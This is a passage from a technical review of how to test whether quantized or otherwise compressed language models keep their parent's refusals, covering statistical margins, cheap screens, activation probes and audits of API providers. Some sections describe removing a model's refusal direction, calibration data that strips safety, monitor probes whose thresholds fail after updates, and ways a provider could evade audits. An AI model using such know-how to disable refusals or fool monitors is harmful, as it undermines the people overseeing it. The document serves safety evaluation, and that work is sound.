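| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

The number of items required depends on churn, not on how hard the questions are. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items. None of Singh's benchmarks measures refusal, so a tester has to estimate the churn for refusal from a pilot run. Kadadekar's tests used 220 harmful prompts. With that many prompts and 5% churn, a non-inferiority test would need a margin of at least about 3.7 points to have 80% power.

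Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The number also rises steeply if the copy really is slightly worse. At the 3.6% churn of the 500-prompt example, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin needs 557 prompts if the true loss is zero. If the true loss is 1.2 points, it needs about 3,460, because the gap between the true loss and the margin shrinks from 2 points to 0.8.

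Leaving out easy prompts saves money, and Kübler and colleagues show that it doesn't make a test worse at detecting a difference. But the margin has to be adjusted to allow the same number of lost refusals. In a set of 500 prompts, a 2-point margin is a net loss of 10 refusals. If the tester drops 250 easy prompts that never flip, the same 10 refusals are 4 points.

### What published claims report

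Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public records of per-item results, each between a model and its compressed copy on one task. The models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. Most of the copies are community quantizations of models from 2023, and the rest are versions of Llama 3.1 that Red Hat's team produced and evaluated.

The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the copy scored exactly the same as its parent, but in 128 of these some answers had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, out of 198 geography questions, the copy got 34 wrong that its parent had got right, and 34 right that its parent had got wrong. McNemar's test gives *p* = 1 for that copy, although a third of its results had changed.

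The ratio of five depends partly on test length. Many of the comparisons use short tests on single school subjects, where chance alone produces sizable net changes. With 12% churn and no true difference, the typical net change would be about 1.7 points on 200 questions but 0.5 points on 2,000. Longer tests would therefore show a higher ratio even if the copies were no different.

Of the 1,707 comparisons, 1,207 (71%) were inconclusive, showing neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. The newer Red Hat copies had about a third as much churn as the older ones, but a similar share of their comparisons were inconclusive.

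Singh then examined 17 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original or nearly so. They came from research papers, model cards and software vendors' documentation. One turned out not to qualify, because its supposed quotation did not appear in the source. Of the remaining 16:

- None declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a figure measured afterwards, such as the percentage of the score that the copy kept.
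- None released the result for each item on the tasks that its claim was about. Three Red Hat model cards released such results for other tasks.
- Five gave too little information for Singh to check the sample size, or made a claim about a kind of score that the method doesn't cover. Two of them presented their main evidence only as a chart.

Singh judged the other 11 against a 2-point margin, estimating the churn from similar comparisons. Ten had used enough items. The original GPTQ paper had used 1,838 and needed 2,010, though that verdict depended on the churn estimate. With the corrected formula, the GPTQ paper falls short at every value in the middle half of the churn estimates, where it needs at least about 1,890 items, and the other ten still pass. The audit found that most of these evaluations were large enough, though outsiders could not check them, and it does not show that any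 of the claims is false.

### When the calibration sample picks the winner

Singh also ran an experiment on the choice between two compression methods. GPTQ and AWQ each quantized four Qwen and Llama models to 4 bits, using five different calibration samples drawn from the same collection of web text. Both methods received identical samples each time. The table gives GPTQ's accuracy minus AWQ's, in percentage points, for three of the eight combinations of model and benchmark:

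| Model and benchmark | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | −1.6 | −2.7 | −4.7 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | −11.1 | −9.8 | −8.0 | −8.8 | −10.7 |

In five of the eight combinations, including the first two in the table, the better method changed with the calibration sample. Two equally good methods would almost always change order at least once across five samples, so which sample is drawn often matters as much as which method is used. The evidence is strongest on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. The mathematics tests used only 1,000 questions, too few to measure most of the gaps between methods precisely. Averaging over the five samples gave a steadier ranking in most cases.

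Singh did not test refusal. If refusals depend on the calibration sample in the same way, a safety test of one GPTQ copy is weak evidence about another GPTQ copy of the same model.

Singh proposes a five-line standard for reporting such comparisons. Here it is with the 500-prompt example filled in:

| Reporting standard | 500-prompt example |
|---|---|
| Declare a margin | A loss of less than 2 points |
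| Run the paired test at that margin | The bound on the loss is 2.6 points, so the copy does not pass |
| Report churn beside net change | Churn of 3.6% (12 losses, 6 gains) and a net loss of 1.2 points |
| Compare the sample size with the size required | 500 prompts, against 557 if the true loss is zero |
| Release the result for every item | A file with both models' labels for each prompt |

For harmful requests, others can repeat the test from the labels alone, so the tester can keep dangerous answers private. The report should also describe the scoring rules. Singh found that changing how a program extracted final answers raised one unquantized model's mathematics score from 23.2% to 56.6%, with no change to the model's output. The stricter rule had rejected many correct answers because they contained a dollar sign.

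### Choosing a margin

Statistics can't determine how much loss is acceptable. Axelsson suggests asking how large a disadvantage would be tolerable given the new treatment's benefits. For a compressed model, the benefits are lower cost and the ability to run on a phone or laptop, and the disadvantage is the harm the extra answers could do. A tester might accept a 2-point loss on requests for insults but not on requests for help with a biological weapon.

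Gringras chose a margin of 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model, and repeated the analysis with margins of 1, 3 and 5 points. Gringras also notes that a 2-point margin means something different when a model starts at 98% than when it starts at 70%.

This matters a great deal for refusal. If the refusal rate falls from 99% to 97%, the loss is only 2 points, but the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse has tripled. A relative margin limits the increase in failures instead. The table compares a 2-point margin with a rule that failures may not rise by more than half:

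| Parent's refusal rate | Failures allowed by a 2-point margin | Failures allowed by the relative margin | Relative margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% to 3% | 1% to 1.5% | 0.5 |
| 97% | 3% to 5% | 3% to 4.5% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10% to 12% | 10% to 15% | 5 |
| 60% | 40% to 42% | 40% to 60% | 20 |

The absolute margin is too loose for a parent that refuses nearly everything, and the relative margin is too loose for one that refuses little. A sensible rule is to declare both and require the copy to meet the stricter one. This can require many more prompts, since at the same churn a 0.5-point margin needs 16 times as many as a 2-point margin. In the 500-prompt example, failures rose 40%, from 15 to 21, but the upper 95% bound on the ratio is about 2.1, so the true failure rate could have doubled.

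A relative margin has to be a percentage of the failure rate, not the success rate. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, gives an example with a margin of 10% of the control group's rate. Applied to a 97% refusal rate, that margin would let failures rise from 3% to 12.7%. Claims that a copy "recovers 99%" of its parent's score have the same weakness, since a copy that recovers 99% of a 99% refusal rate has about twice as many failures as its parent.

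Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They replaced one of the two people who read each mammogram with a Google AI system, analyzed the scans of 45,602 women, and set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance, based on earlier studies. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, was 48.0% with two human readers and 49.2% with the AI. Both figures are low because the study counted cancers that were discovered up to 39 months later. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.7 to 3.2 points, so the AI easily met the margin.

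The study used the same 5-point margin for specificity, the share of healthy women whom the readers correctly did not recall. Specificity was 96.5% with two human readers, so the margin would have allowed false recalls to rise from 3.5% to 8.5% of healthy women. False recalls fell slightly instead. Warren and colleagues suggest that future studies consider separate margins for sensitivity and specificity.

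*Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) allowed an even larger loss of specificity, 10 points, partly because of variability in a pilot study. Variability is a good reason to use more cases, but it does not make a false alarm less harmful. The dentists' specificity rose by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.7, so this result would have met a 1-point margin.

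Some rules from medicine don't suit language models. Axelsson describes a common guideline that the margin should be no more than half the standard treatment's proven advantage over a placebo. If safety training raised a model's refusal rate from 20% to 97%, half that advantage would be about 38 points, and a copy could fall within the margin while refusing only about 60% of harmful requests.

A margin chosen after seeing the data proves little, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore describes margins derived from its data only as bounds on the effects it can exclude. A tester can likewise report that the results on the 500 prompts rule out a loss of more than 2.6 points, without calling the copy equivalent.

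Losses within the margin can also add up. If the margin is 2 points, an 8-bit copy can lose just under 2 points against the original, and a 4-bit copy can lose just under 2 points against the 8-bit one. Both pass, but the 4-bit copy is nearly 4 points worse than the original. Axelsson calls this "biocreep". Comparing every copy with the original model prevents it.

### Failures too rare to see

If a copy answers none of 300 harmful prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of passing all 300, which is just under 5%. With no failures in *n* trials, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

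The 3/*n* rule also applies to comparisons. If a copy neither loses nor gains any refusals in 300 prompts, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the tester knew the true loss exactly. Under the rule, the copy could still lose refusals on 1% of such prompts. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmful requests would answer 10,000 that the parent would have refused.

These bounds assume that the judge recognizes every failure, and they hold only for prompts like those in the test. They do not cover a deliberate search for failures, which needs its own test.

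### Many tests and related prompts

A tester who compares 20 categories of harm at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant loss in an unchanged copy, if the categories are independent. Holm's method keeps that chance to at most 5%. It compares the smallest of *k* *p*-values with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Wu and colleagues instead fixed the order of their tests in advance and tested reading time only after the tests of both main outcomes had succeeded.

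If the copy has to pass a non-inferiority test in every category, no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary, because a copy that is unacceptable in any one category has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Requiring a pass in every category also reduces overall power. With ten independent categories and 80% power in each, an unchanged copy would pass all ten only 11% of the time, so each category needs many more prompts.

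A developer who tests many copies and releases whichever one passes may release a copy that passed by luck. If 20 copies all have a loss exactly equal to the margin, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developer should test the chosen copy again on new prompts.

Pooling the categories avoids the loss of power but can hide serious changes. ReAct and another of Gringras's setups both met the 2-point margin on the pooled benchmarks, but the separate results, in percentage points of measured safety, were less reassuring:

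| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusal) | −5.2 | −0.5 |
| All four pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 |

ReAct passed the pooled test despite a drop of more than five points on the refusal benchmark. A safety report should therefore give the result for the worst category as well as the average. To bound the worst loss, the tester can resample the prompts many times and record the largest loss each time. *Sample-Conditional Mixtures of Entropy Estimators for Short Sequences* did something similar for the worst of nine comparisons between two statistical methods.

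All the formulas above assume that the prompts are independent, but test sets often contain several versions of the same request. Suppose the 500 prompts are really 50 requests, each in 10 different jailbreak wordings. If a copy loses its refusal for one wording, it is more likely to lose it for the others. As with correlated judges, the variance then grows by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

where *k* is the number of prompts per request and ρ is the correlation between the changes on two versions of one request. With *k* = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 135 independent ones. The bound on the loss rises from 2.6 points to 3.9.

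The tester can allow for this by resampling whole requests, with all their versions, instead of single prompts. Gringras did so 2,000 times, keeping all the models' answers to each question together. Warren and colleagues grouped the mammograms that the same pair of readers had judged, and used Obuchowski's extension of McNemar's test to clustered data. Repeated answers to one prompt also need to be grouped, because ten answers to each of 50 prompts are not equivalent to answers to 500 independent prompts.

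## Cheap screens and internal probes as substitutes for a full test

Showing that one compressed copy is no worse than its parent can take thousands of prompts, plus human labels to check the judge. A popular model may have dozens of copies in different formats and at different precisions, and few testers would have the resources to test each one fully. A screen that takes much less work would help if it could pick out the copies most likely to have lost refusals. Researchers have tried screens based on the wording of a copy's refusals and others based on its activations.

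### An index of refusal wording

Models trained to refuse tend to do so in stock phrases. In Kadadekar's study, copies that refused less often also tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways and to write longer ones. His Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines four features of a copy's refusals. The table shows how they changed in the copy with the largest loss by phrase search, the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B:

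| Feature | Meaning | Change from parent |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-prefix share | Share of refusals that begin with the most common opening | −0.335 |
| Unique-prefix rate | Number of different openings divided by number of refusals | +0.405 |
| Prefix entropy | How evenly the refusals are spread over the openings | +0.319 |
| Refusal length | Average number of tokens in a refusal | +67.89 |

The index takes the size of each change, ignoring its sign, and scales it so that the smallest change in the study becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. It then adds up the scaled changes *φᵢ* with weights *wᵢ*:

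RTSI = Σ *wᵢφᵢ*

Each weight is proportional to how strongly the feature correlated with lost refusals across the study's 45 compressed copies. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ copy in the table scored 0.43. Every copy that scores 0.10 or more gets a direct safety test.

The index flagged 22 of the 45 copies and put the other 23 in the low-risk group. The flagged copies included all ten that Kadadekar had classed as dangerous or nearly so, meaning their refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 points while their quality held up. The other 12 flagged copies included two of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had lost both refusals and quality. The best single feature, the unique-prefix rate, flagged nine of the ten when it also put 23 copies in the low-risk group.

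The unique-prefix rate may do well because it rises as refusals become rarer, even if their wording stays the same. If a model refuses 79 times and always begins the same way, its rate is 1/79. If a copy uses the same opening but refuses only ten times, its rate is 1/10.

Kadadekar also tried the change in refusal rate as a screen and reports that it flagged only eight of the ten. But he defined the ten partly by a fall of at least 10 points in refusal rate, so a 10-point cutoff on that same rate would have flagged them all. The comparison must have used a different refusal count or cutoff, which makes the eight-of-ten result a poor baseline.

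### What ten out of ten shows

The index caught all ten dangerous copies, but it could still miss some in a larger sample. If its true detection rate were 72%, it would catch all ten about 4% of the time. Kadadekar reports 0.72 as the 95% lower bound on that rate, using the Wilson formula, which simplifies to *n*/(*n* + 1.96²) when all *n* trials succeed. For ten trials, this gives 10/13.84.

Even that bound is optimistic, because it treats the ten copies as independent. They come from five parents, and Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral-7B supplied three each. If copies of one parent behaved identically, the study would have only five independent cases and the bound would be 0.57. Ten cases are also too few to show that the index is better than its best single feature, since their results differ by one copy.

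Fitting the index to the same copies it is tested on also makes it look better than it is. Kadadekar checked this by leaving out each copy in turn, refitting the weights and scaling on the other 44, and scoring the one left out, and the results did not change. But other copies of the same parent stayed in the fitting data, and he had chosen the four features and the cutoff after seeing all 45 copies. Leaving out all copies of one parent at a time would be a harder test.

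The phrase-search labels are also a problem because they miss refusals in unfamiliar words. An index of changes in refusal wording will tend to flag the same copies that phrase search mislabels. One of the ten was a 3-bit GGUF copy, but by a language-model judge's labels, no copy in that format had lost as much as 10 points, so the index and phrase search may both have been wrong about it.

Kadadekar found no public set of refusals from several compressed versions of one model, so he tested the index on published answers from two unrelated models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B. Because Vicuna had refused none of the 100 requests, its features were undefined, and the calculation returned 0.0, or low risk. He treats that result as insufficient data. Anyone using the index needs to do the same, or a compressed model that has stopped refusing altogether could pass.

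The index doesn't save much work either. It needs the copy's answers to harmful prompts, so it replaces only the judging. Kadadekar's full safety evaluation took about 35 GPU-hours to generate answers and 15 to judge them, or roughly one GPU-hour per copy. A direct test with 100 of those prompts would take minutes. If a copy had stopped refusing 20% of the prompts and hadn't started refusing any others, the standard error of the measured loss would be only about four points. A screen for large losses is worth using only if it does better than this short test.

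### The refusal direction

Internal probes avoid generating answers by reading the model's activations while it processes a prompt. At each layer, the activations for one token are a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. A researcher averages these lists over harmful requests, averages them again over harmless requests, and subtracts:

*r* = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

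Arditi and co-workers showed in 2024 that removing the refusal direction from a model's activations makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that the direction works the same way in compressed Llama models.

Chhabra and Khalili compared each copy's refusal direction with its parent's by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Quantized copies scored between 0.99 and 0.996, and pruned copies, with half their weights deleted, scored between 0.34 and 0.90. They concluded that quantized models keep their parents' safety because they keep the direction, but they report no attack success rates for the quantized copies. Their results for pruned copies suggest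 that cosine similarity predicts safety poorly. Two pruned versions of Llama-2-7B had almost the same similarity, 0.35 and 0.34, but one answered 17% of blunt harmful requests and the other 60%, compared with 16% for the parent.

Kadadekar measured the direction in his 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies and found a cosine above 0.97 in every one, including copies whose refusals had collapsed. He also examined "safety-associated" neurons, the 5% in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in the others, a highly significant difference, but the ratio was no higher in the dangerous copies. Probes of the model's uncertainty about its first token and of its confidence were no better at identifying those copies.

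Two limits of the experiment weaken these null results as evidence against probes. Most of the 11 copies had lost refusals, so there were few, if any, intact copies to compare with the damaged ones. The experiment also ran the probes on parent and copy in the same programming library, so if part of the refusal loss came from the change of software, missing that part would not be a fault in the probes.

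A high cosine is also hard to interpret without knowing how much it varies by chance. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculated how closely two estimates of the same direction should agree if they come from separate sets of prompts:

expected cosine ≈ 1/(1 + 4/*κ*), with *κ* = *nρ*²/*d*

Here *n* is the number of prompts of each kind, *d* is the length of the list of activations, and *ρ* is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread in one activation. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, 89 prompts of each kind gave an expected cosine of 0.982. The cosine between an 8-bit copy and its parent was 0.9999, so Varshney detected no change in direction. For a 4-bit copy it was 0.965, clearly below the 0.980 between separate sets of prompts within that copy, so the direction had changed. A cosine of 0.97 could therefore reflect a real change,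 although not necessarily one that affects refusals.

Chhabra and Khalili do report a sample size for their cosine of 0.996 (128 prompts of each kind), although Varshney objects that the figure cannot be judged without one. Extending Varshney's measurements to Llama-2-7B at that sample size gives an expected cosine between 0.967 and 0.987, so the direction seems to have barely changed. It remains unknown whether those copies still refused.

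### Classifiers trained on the parent

A probe can also be a classifier trained to recognize harmful requests from the parent's activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of safety probe on two models and applied them unchanged to modified versions. In 840 tests on quantized copies, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% and never dropped below 0.70. After fine-tuning, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of tests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that harmfulness probes trained on a base model still worked on reasoning models distilled from it.

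A stable AUC is good news for anyone who uses an internal probe to monitor a model, but it is weak evidence that the model still refuses. It shows that the copy's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, not how the copy responds to them. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a concurrent study of compressed models that reached the same conclusion.

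A probe used as a monitor can fail even when its AUC is stable, if its threshold no longer suits the updated model. Across 16 public model updates, Shire and Kim found that the AUC never changed by more than 0.006, but in one case the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. These updates were new model releases, not quantized copies. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts returned the rate to its target in the updates where they tested this.

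### Silent Alarm and danger recognition

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, developed a protocol for comparing how well models recognize danger at different precisions. It uses the Jacobian lens, a method that translates the activations at each layer into words the model is ready to use later in its answer. The protocol has four steps:

1. Give the model 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming.
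2. At the last token of each prompt, before any answer, list the top 100 words at every layer.
3. Count how many belong to a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous", in several languages.
4. Calculate the SafetyAUC, which is the AUC for separating harmful from harmless prompts by this count.

A similar score for words such as "sure" and "step" measures how ready the model is to comply. The "safety headroom" is the SafetyAUC minus the amount by which this compliance score exceeds 0.5.

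The team tested six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and compared the results with the models' answers, scored by the StrongREJECT grader. At 8 bits, the SafetyAUC never fell. These are the results at 4 bits:

| Model | SafetyAUC, 16-bit | Change at 4 bits | Change in headroom | Harmful answers, 16-bit | Harmful answers, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.000 | −0.013 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
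| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | −0.006 | −0.044 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | −0.004 | −0.052 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | −0.041 | −0.088 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | +0.003 | 0.000 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | +0.086 | +0.073 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Qwen3-1.7B had the largest internal drop at 4 bits but gave slightly fewer harmful answers. Prosvirnin and colleagues argue that the protocol can detect damage before it appears in behavior. That is possible, since other attacks might have exposed a weakness, but none of their copies is an example of it. No 4-bit copy became more harmful, so the experiment also can't show how often the protocol would miss one that did.

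SafetyAUC identified the model whose refusals had been deliberately removed. It was less useful for the version with extra safety training, which recognized danger as well as any model but had a harmful-answer rate of 34.5%. The team attributes much of that rate to the grader, which gives its lowest scores to plain refusals, while this model's answers explain the problem and offer an alternative. They recommend using the screen before behavioral tests and say that passing it does not certify a model as safe.

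### A score for alignment with the parent's refusals

The Refusal Alignment Score (RAS), from Huang and colleagues, compares each tested model's activations with a fixed refusal direction taken from a reference model. It computes the cosine between the two on 11 harmful requests and 11 jailbreak versions of them, averaged over selected layers. It then converts the drop from the reference into a score from 0 to 100, using five to seven related models with known attack success rates.

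Huang and colleagues validated RAS on 18 further models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. RAS had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that failed, and a rank correlation of 0.851. It ordered 83% of pairs correctly. With calibration data already available, scoring five Llama models took 15 minutes, compared with 48 minutes for generating and judging answers.

The 18 models were fine-tuned versions, some deliberately stripped of refusals, and none was labeled as quantized. A score that separates intact models from deliberately broken ones may still fail to detect a ten-point loss from rounding. Quantization barely moves the refusal direction, so RAS might give most quantized copies nearly the same score as their parent, whether or not they still refused.

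RAS also gives every reference model a score of about 97.7, although the three references answered between 11% and 24% of harmful requests. Among the calibration models, an "uncensored" Llama answered 94% of direct requests, while another model with about the same alignment on those requests answered 28%. The method also requires matching layers and activations, so it can't be used on most distilled students of a different size.

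### What would validate a screen

Radiologists face the same question with model observers, and they trust one only for tasks on which researchers have shown that its results track those of human readers. An observer validated for detecting a lesion at a known position still needs separate validation for search tasks. By that standard, evidence supports using RAS to compare fine-tuned versions of three models, and using RTSI only on the copies used to build it. No evidence yet supports using Silent Alarm to detect refusals lost through quantization.

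A proper validation would fix the features, weights and cutoff in advance, then apply the screen to copies of new model families in new formats. Every copy would also get the full safety test, including those the screen rates low-risk, because otherwise the screen's misses would go undetected. Parent and copy should run on the same software, and the refusal labels should come from a judge that researchers have checked against human labels.

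The most important result is the miss rate, the share of dangerous copies that the screen clears. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester must screen about 30 dangerous copies without a miss to show that this rate is below 10%, and the copies should preferably come from 30 different parents. Only three of Kadadekar's 34 compressed GGUF copies were dangerous or nearly so, and at that rate a tester would need about 340 copies to find 30. Deliberately damaging copies would be quicker, but a screen may detect heavy damage more easily than the moderate losses that matter most.

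Until someone measures the miss rate, a low-risk score is a weak reason to skip a test. If RTSI catches 72% of dangerous copies, the lower bound for its catch rate, and dangerous copies are as common as in Kadadekar's study, about one in nine of the copies it clears would be dangerous, compared with two in nine of all copies. A tester can still use the score to decide which copies to test first, and run the full test on a random sample of the cleared copies to estimate how many dangerous ones the screen misses.

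## Testing the copy that users get, and repairing one that fails

The result of a screening or a full test applies only to the file tested and the settings used. A user who downloads another file with a similar name, or runs the same file in different software, may get a model that behaves differently.

### What a precision label leaves out

Ferrara checked how many bits quantized files really use. He read the size and number format of every stored block of weights, added up the bits and divided by the number of weights:

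| File and label | Measured bits per weight | Excess over the label | Times smaller than at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, "4-bit" | 5.24 | 31% | 3.1 |
| Qwen, "3-bit" | 4.31 | 44% | 3.7 |
| Qwen, "2-bit" | 2.79 | 39% | 5.7 |
| Gemma, "2-bit" | 2.22 | 11% | 7.2 |
| Bonsai, "1-bit" | 1.13 | 13% | 14.2 |

In the "2-bit" Qwen file, for example, the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights, average about 2.1 bits, but the attention weights average 3.55 bits and the output layer 4.53.

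Ferrara's measurements show that labels overstate compression, by at most 44%. His opinion article of August 2026 stated the opposite, that labels understate it "by a factor of three to 14", but 3 to 14 is how many times smaller quantization made the models. The direction of the error matters to a tester because a good result for a "3-bit" file that stores 4.31 bits per weight is weak evidence about a file that really stores three.

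A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies a file even when another file has the same measured average but has its rounding errors in different layers. Ferrara recorded the software version and sampling settings of his runs but not the hashes of the model files.

### Calibration data and settings

Some quantization methods also train the model, and the training examples can then matter more than the number of bits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested three such methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. AQLM adjusts the model after quantizing it, LLM-QAT trains all the weights with simulated rounding, and QLoRA trains small added matrices on top of a quantized model. Each method used either ten harmless conversations or ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The original model's attack success rate was 0.3%. These are the copies' rates:

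| Method | 8-bit, harmless examples | 4-bit, harmless examples | 4-bit, harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 85.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that every quantization technique they tested weakens safety. But the 8-bit copies were almost as unsafe as the 4-bit ones, which suggests that training weakened safety much more than rounding did. Either way, a developer who quantizes with one set of examples can't rely on a safety test of a copy quantized with a different set.

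Sampling settings, which control how a model picks its words, can have as large an effect. Chen and colleagues varied them when testing AWQ, a quantization method that involves no training. Under one setting, the 4-bit Llama copy answered 42.4% of harmful requests and the unquantized model answered 25.1%, so quantization added about 17 points. Comparing 42.4% with the unquantized model's 0.3% under its usual settings would wrongly attribute the whole difference to quantization.

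Many models let the user switch written reasoning on or off, and test results from one mode may not hold for the other. In Ferrara's tests with requests for advice and stories, reasoning before answering lowered the share of answers that endorsed stereotypes by 9.5 to 15.1 points for Qwen, but by at most 1.8 points for Gemma. Reasoning also hid damage to Bonsai, whose score on multiple-choice bias questions dropped 7.7 points with reasoning off but only 0.5 points with it on.

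The limit on answer length can reverse a ranking. With reasoning on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the "2-bit" Gemma copy endorsed stereotypes slightly less often than the "4-bit" one (19.3% against 20.9%). With twice the limit, it endorsed them more often (20.4% against 16.1%). The "2-bit" copy tended to repeat itself, and the shorter limit cut off many of its answers. Ferrara bases no claim on either comparison.

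### Changes in serving software

Updating a serving program usually matters less than switching to another one. Ferrara regenerated three sets of answers with a different version of llama.cpp, and every estimate based on Claude's labels stayed within its original confidence interval. However, one borderline result, a rise in endorsement measured only on answers that continued the article, shrank from 3.5 points to 2.3, which put it below his 3-point margin.

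Speculative decoding is a larger change, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. This is faster than having the main model generate them one by one. At temperature 0, the main model keeps a proposed token only if it would have chosen that token itself, so in theory the draft model can't affect the answer, but a software bug could let it.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether adding a draft model changes a model's answers, using three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models and 16,783 paired samples. Of 27 comparisons between answers with and without a draft model, 25 met an equivalence margin of 3 percentage points. The other two were tests of knowledge and science, not safety, and the measured difference in both was zero. Kadadekar explains these two results by saying that both versions scored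 100%, which is implausible for models this small.

The strongest evidence comes from a test in which Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, this draft refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal draft. The main model's output was identical with either draft in all 4,006 samples.

Kadadekar also switched the arithmetic from one 16-bit number format to another. Only 36% to 53% of outputs stayed identical (the abstract wrongly gives this as the share that changed). He reports that every safety score stayed equivalent within 3 points, but one score on jailbreak prompts moved by 2.7 points. The result for the number format is inconclusive because, by the paired formula, a measured change of 2.7 points can show equivalence within 3 points only with at least about 7,900 samples, and this part of the study had 4,006 per pair of models across all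 tasks.

The result for speculative decoding is more convincing because most outputs didn't change, but it covers only one version of the serving program vLLM at temperature 0. When a model samples its words, some versions of speculative decoding loosen the check on the draft model's suggestions to gain speed, which could let the draft model influence the answer.

### Checking what a provider serves

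People who use a model through an online service can't inspect the file the provider runs, and the provider might quantize the model to save money without telling them. If the weights are public, a tester can run a trusted copy and compare its output with the provider's.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester sends about 25 prompts to both the provider and the trusted copy and collects about ten answers to each. The similarity *k* of two answers to one prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If *p* and *p′* are answers from the trusted copy, and *q* and *q′* are answers from the provider, the distance is

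MMD = average *k*(*p*, *p′*) + average *k*(*q*, *q′*) − 2 × average *k*(*p*, *q*)

The distance is large when answers from one source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. To see how large it gets by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time.

In simulations, the test detected quantization and other changes with a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 combinations of provider and Llama model in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven behaved differently from the weights Meta had released. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantization, a hidden watermark or a mistake in the sampling code.

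Replaying a provider's answers through a trusted copy of the model is more sensitive. *DiFR* (2025) collects the provider's answers at temperature 0, runs the same text through the trusted copy and measures how far the provider's tokens depart from the ones that copy would choose. This method distinguished 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens.

A dishonest provider could try to defeat such checks by recognizing test prompts and sending only those to the right model, or by mixing answers from two models, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore measured how well several tests detect a 4-bit copy that writes only some of the answers. Secure hardware that proves which program it is running could give a stronger guarantee, but only if providers adopt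 it.

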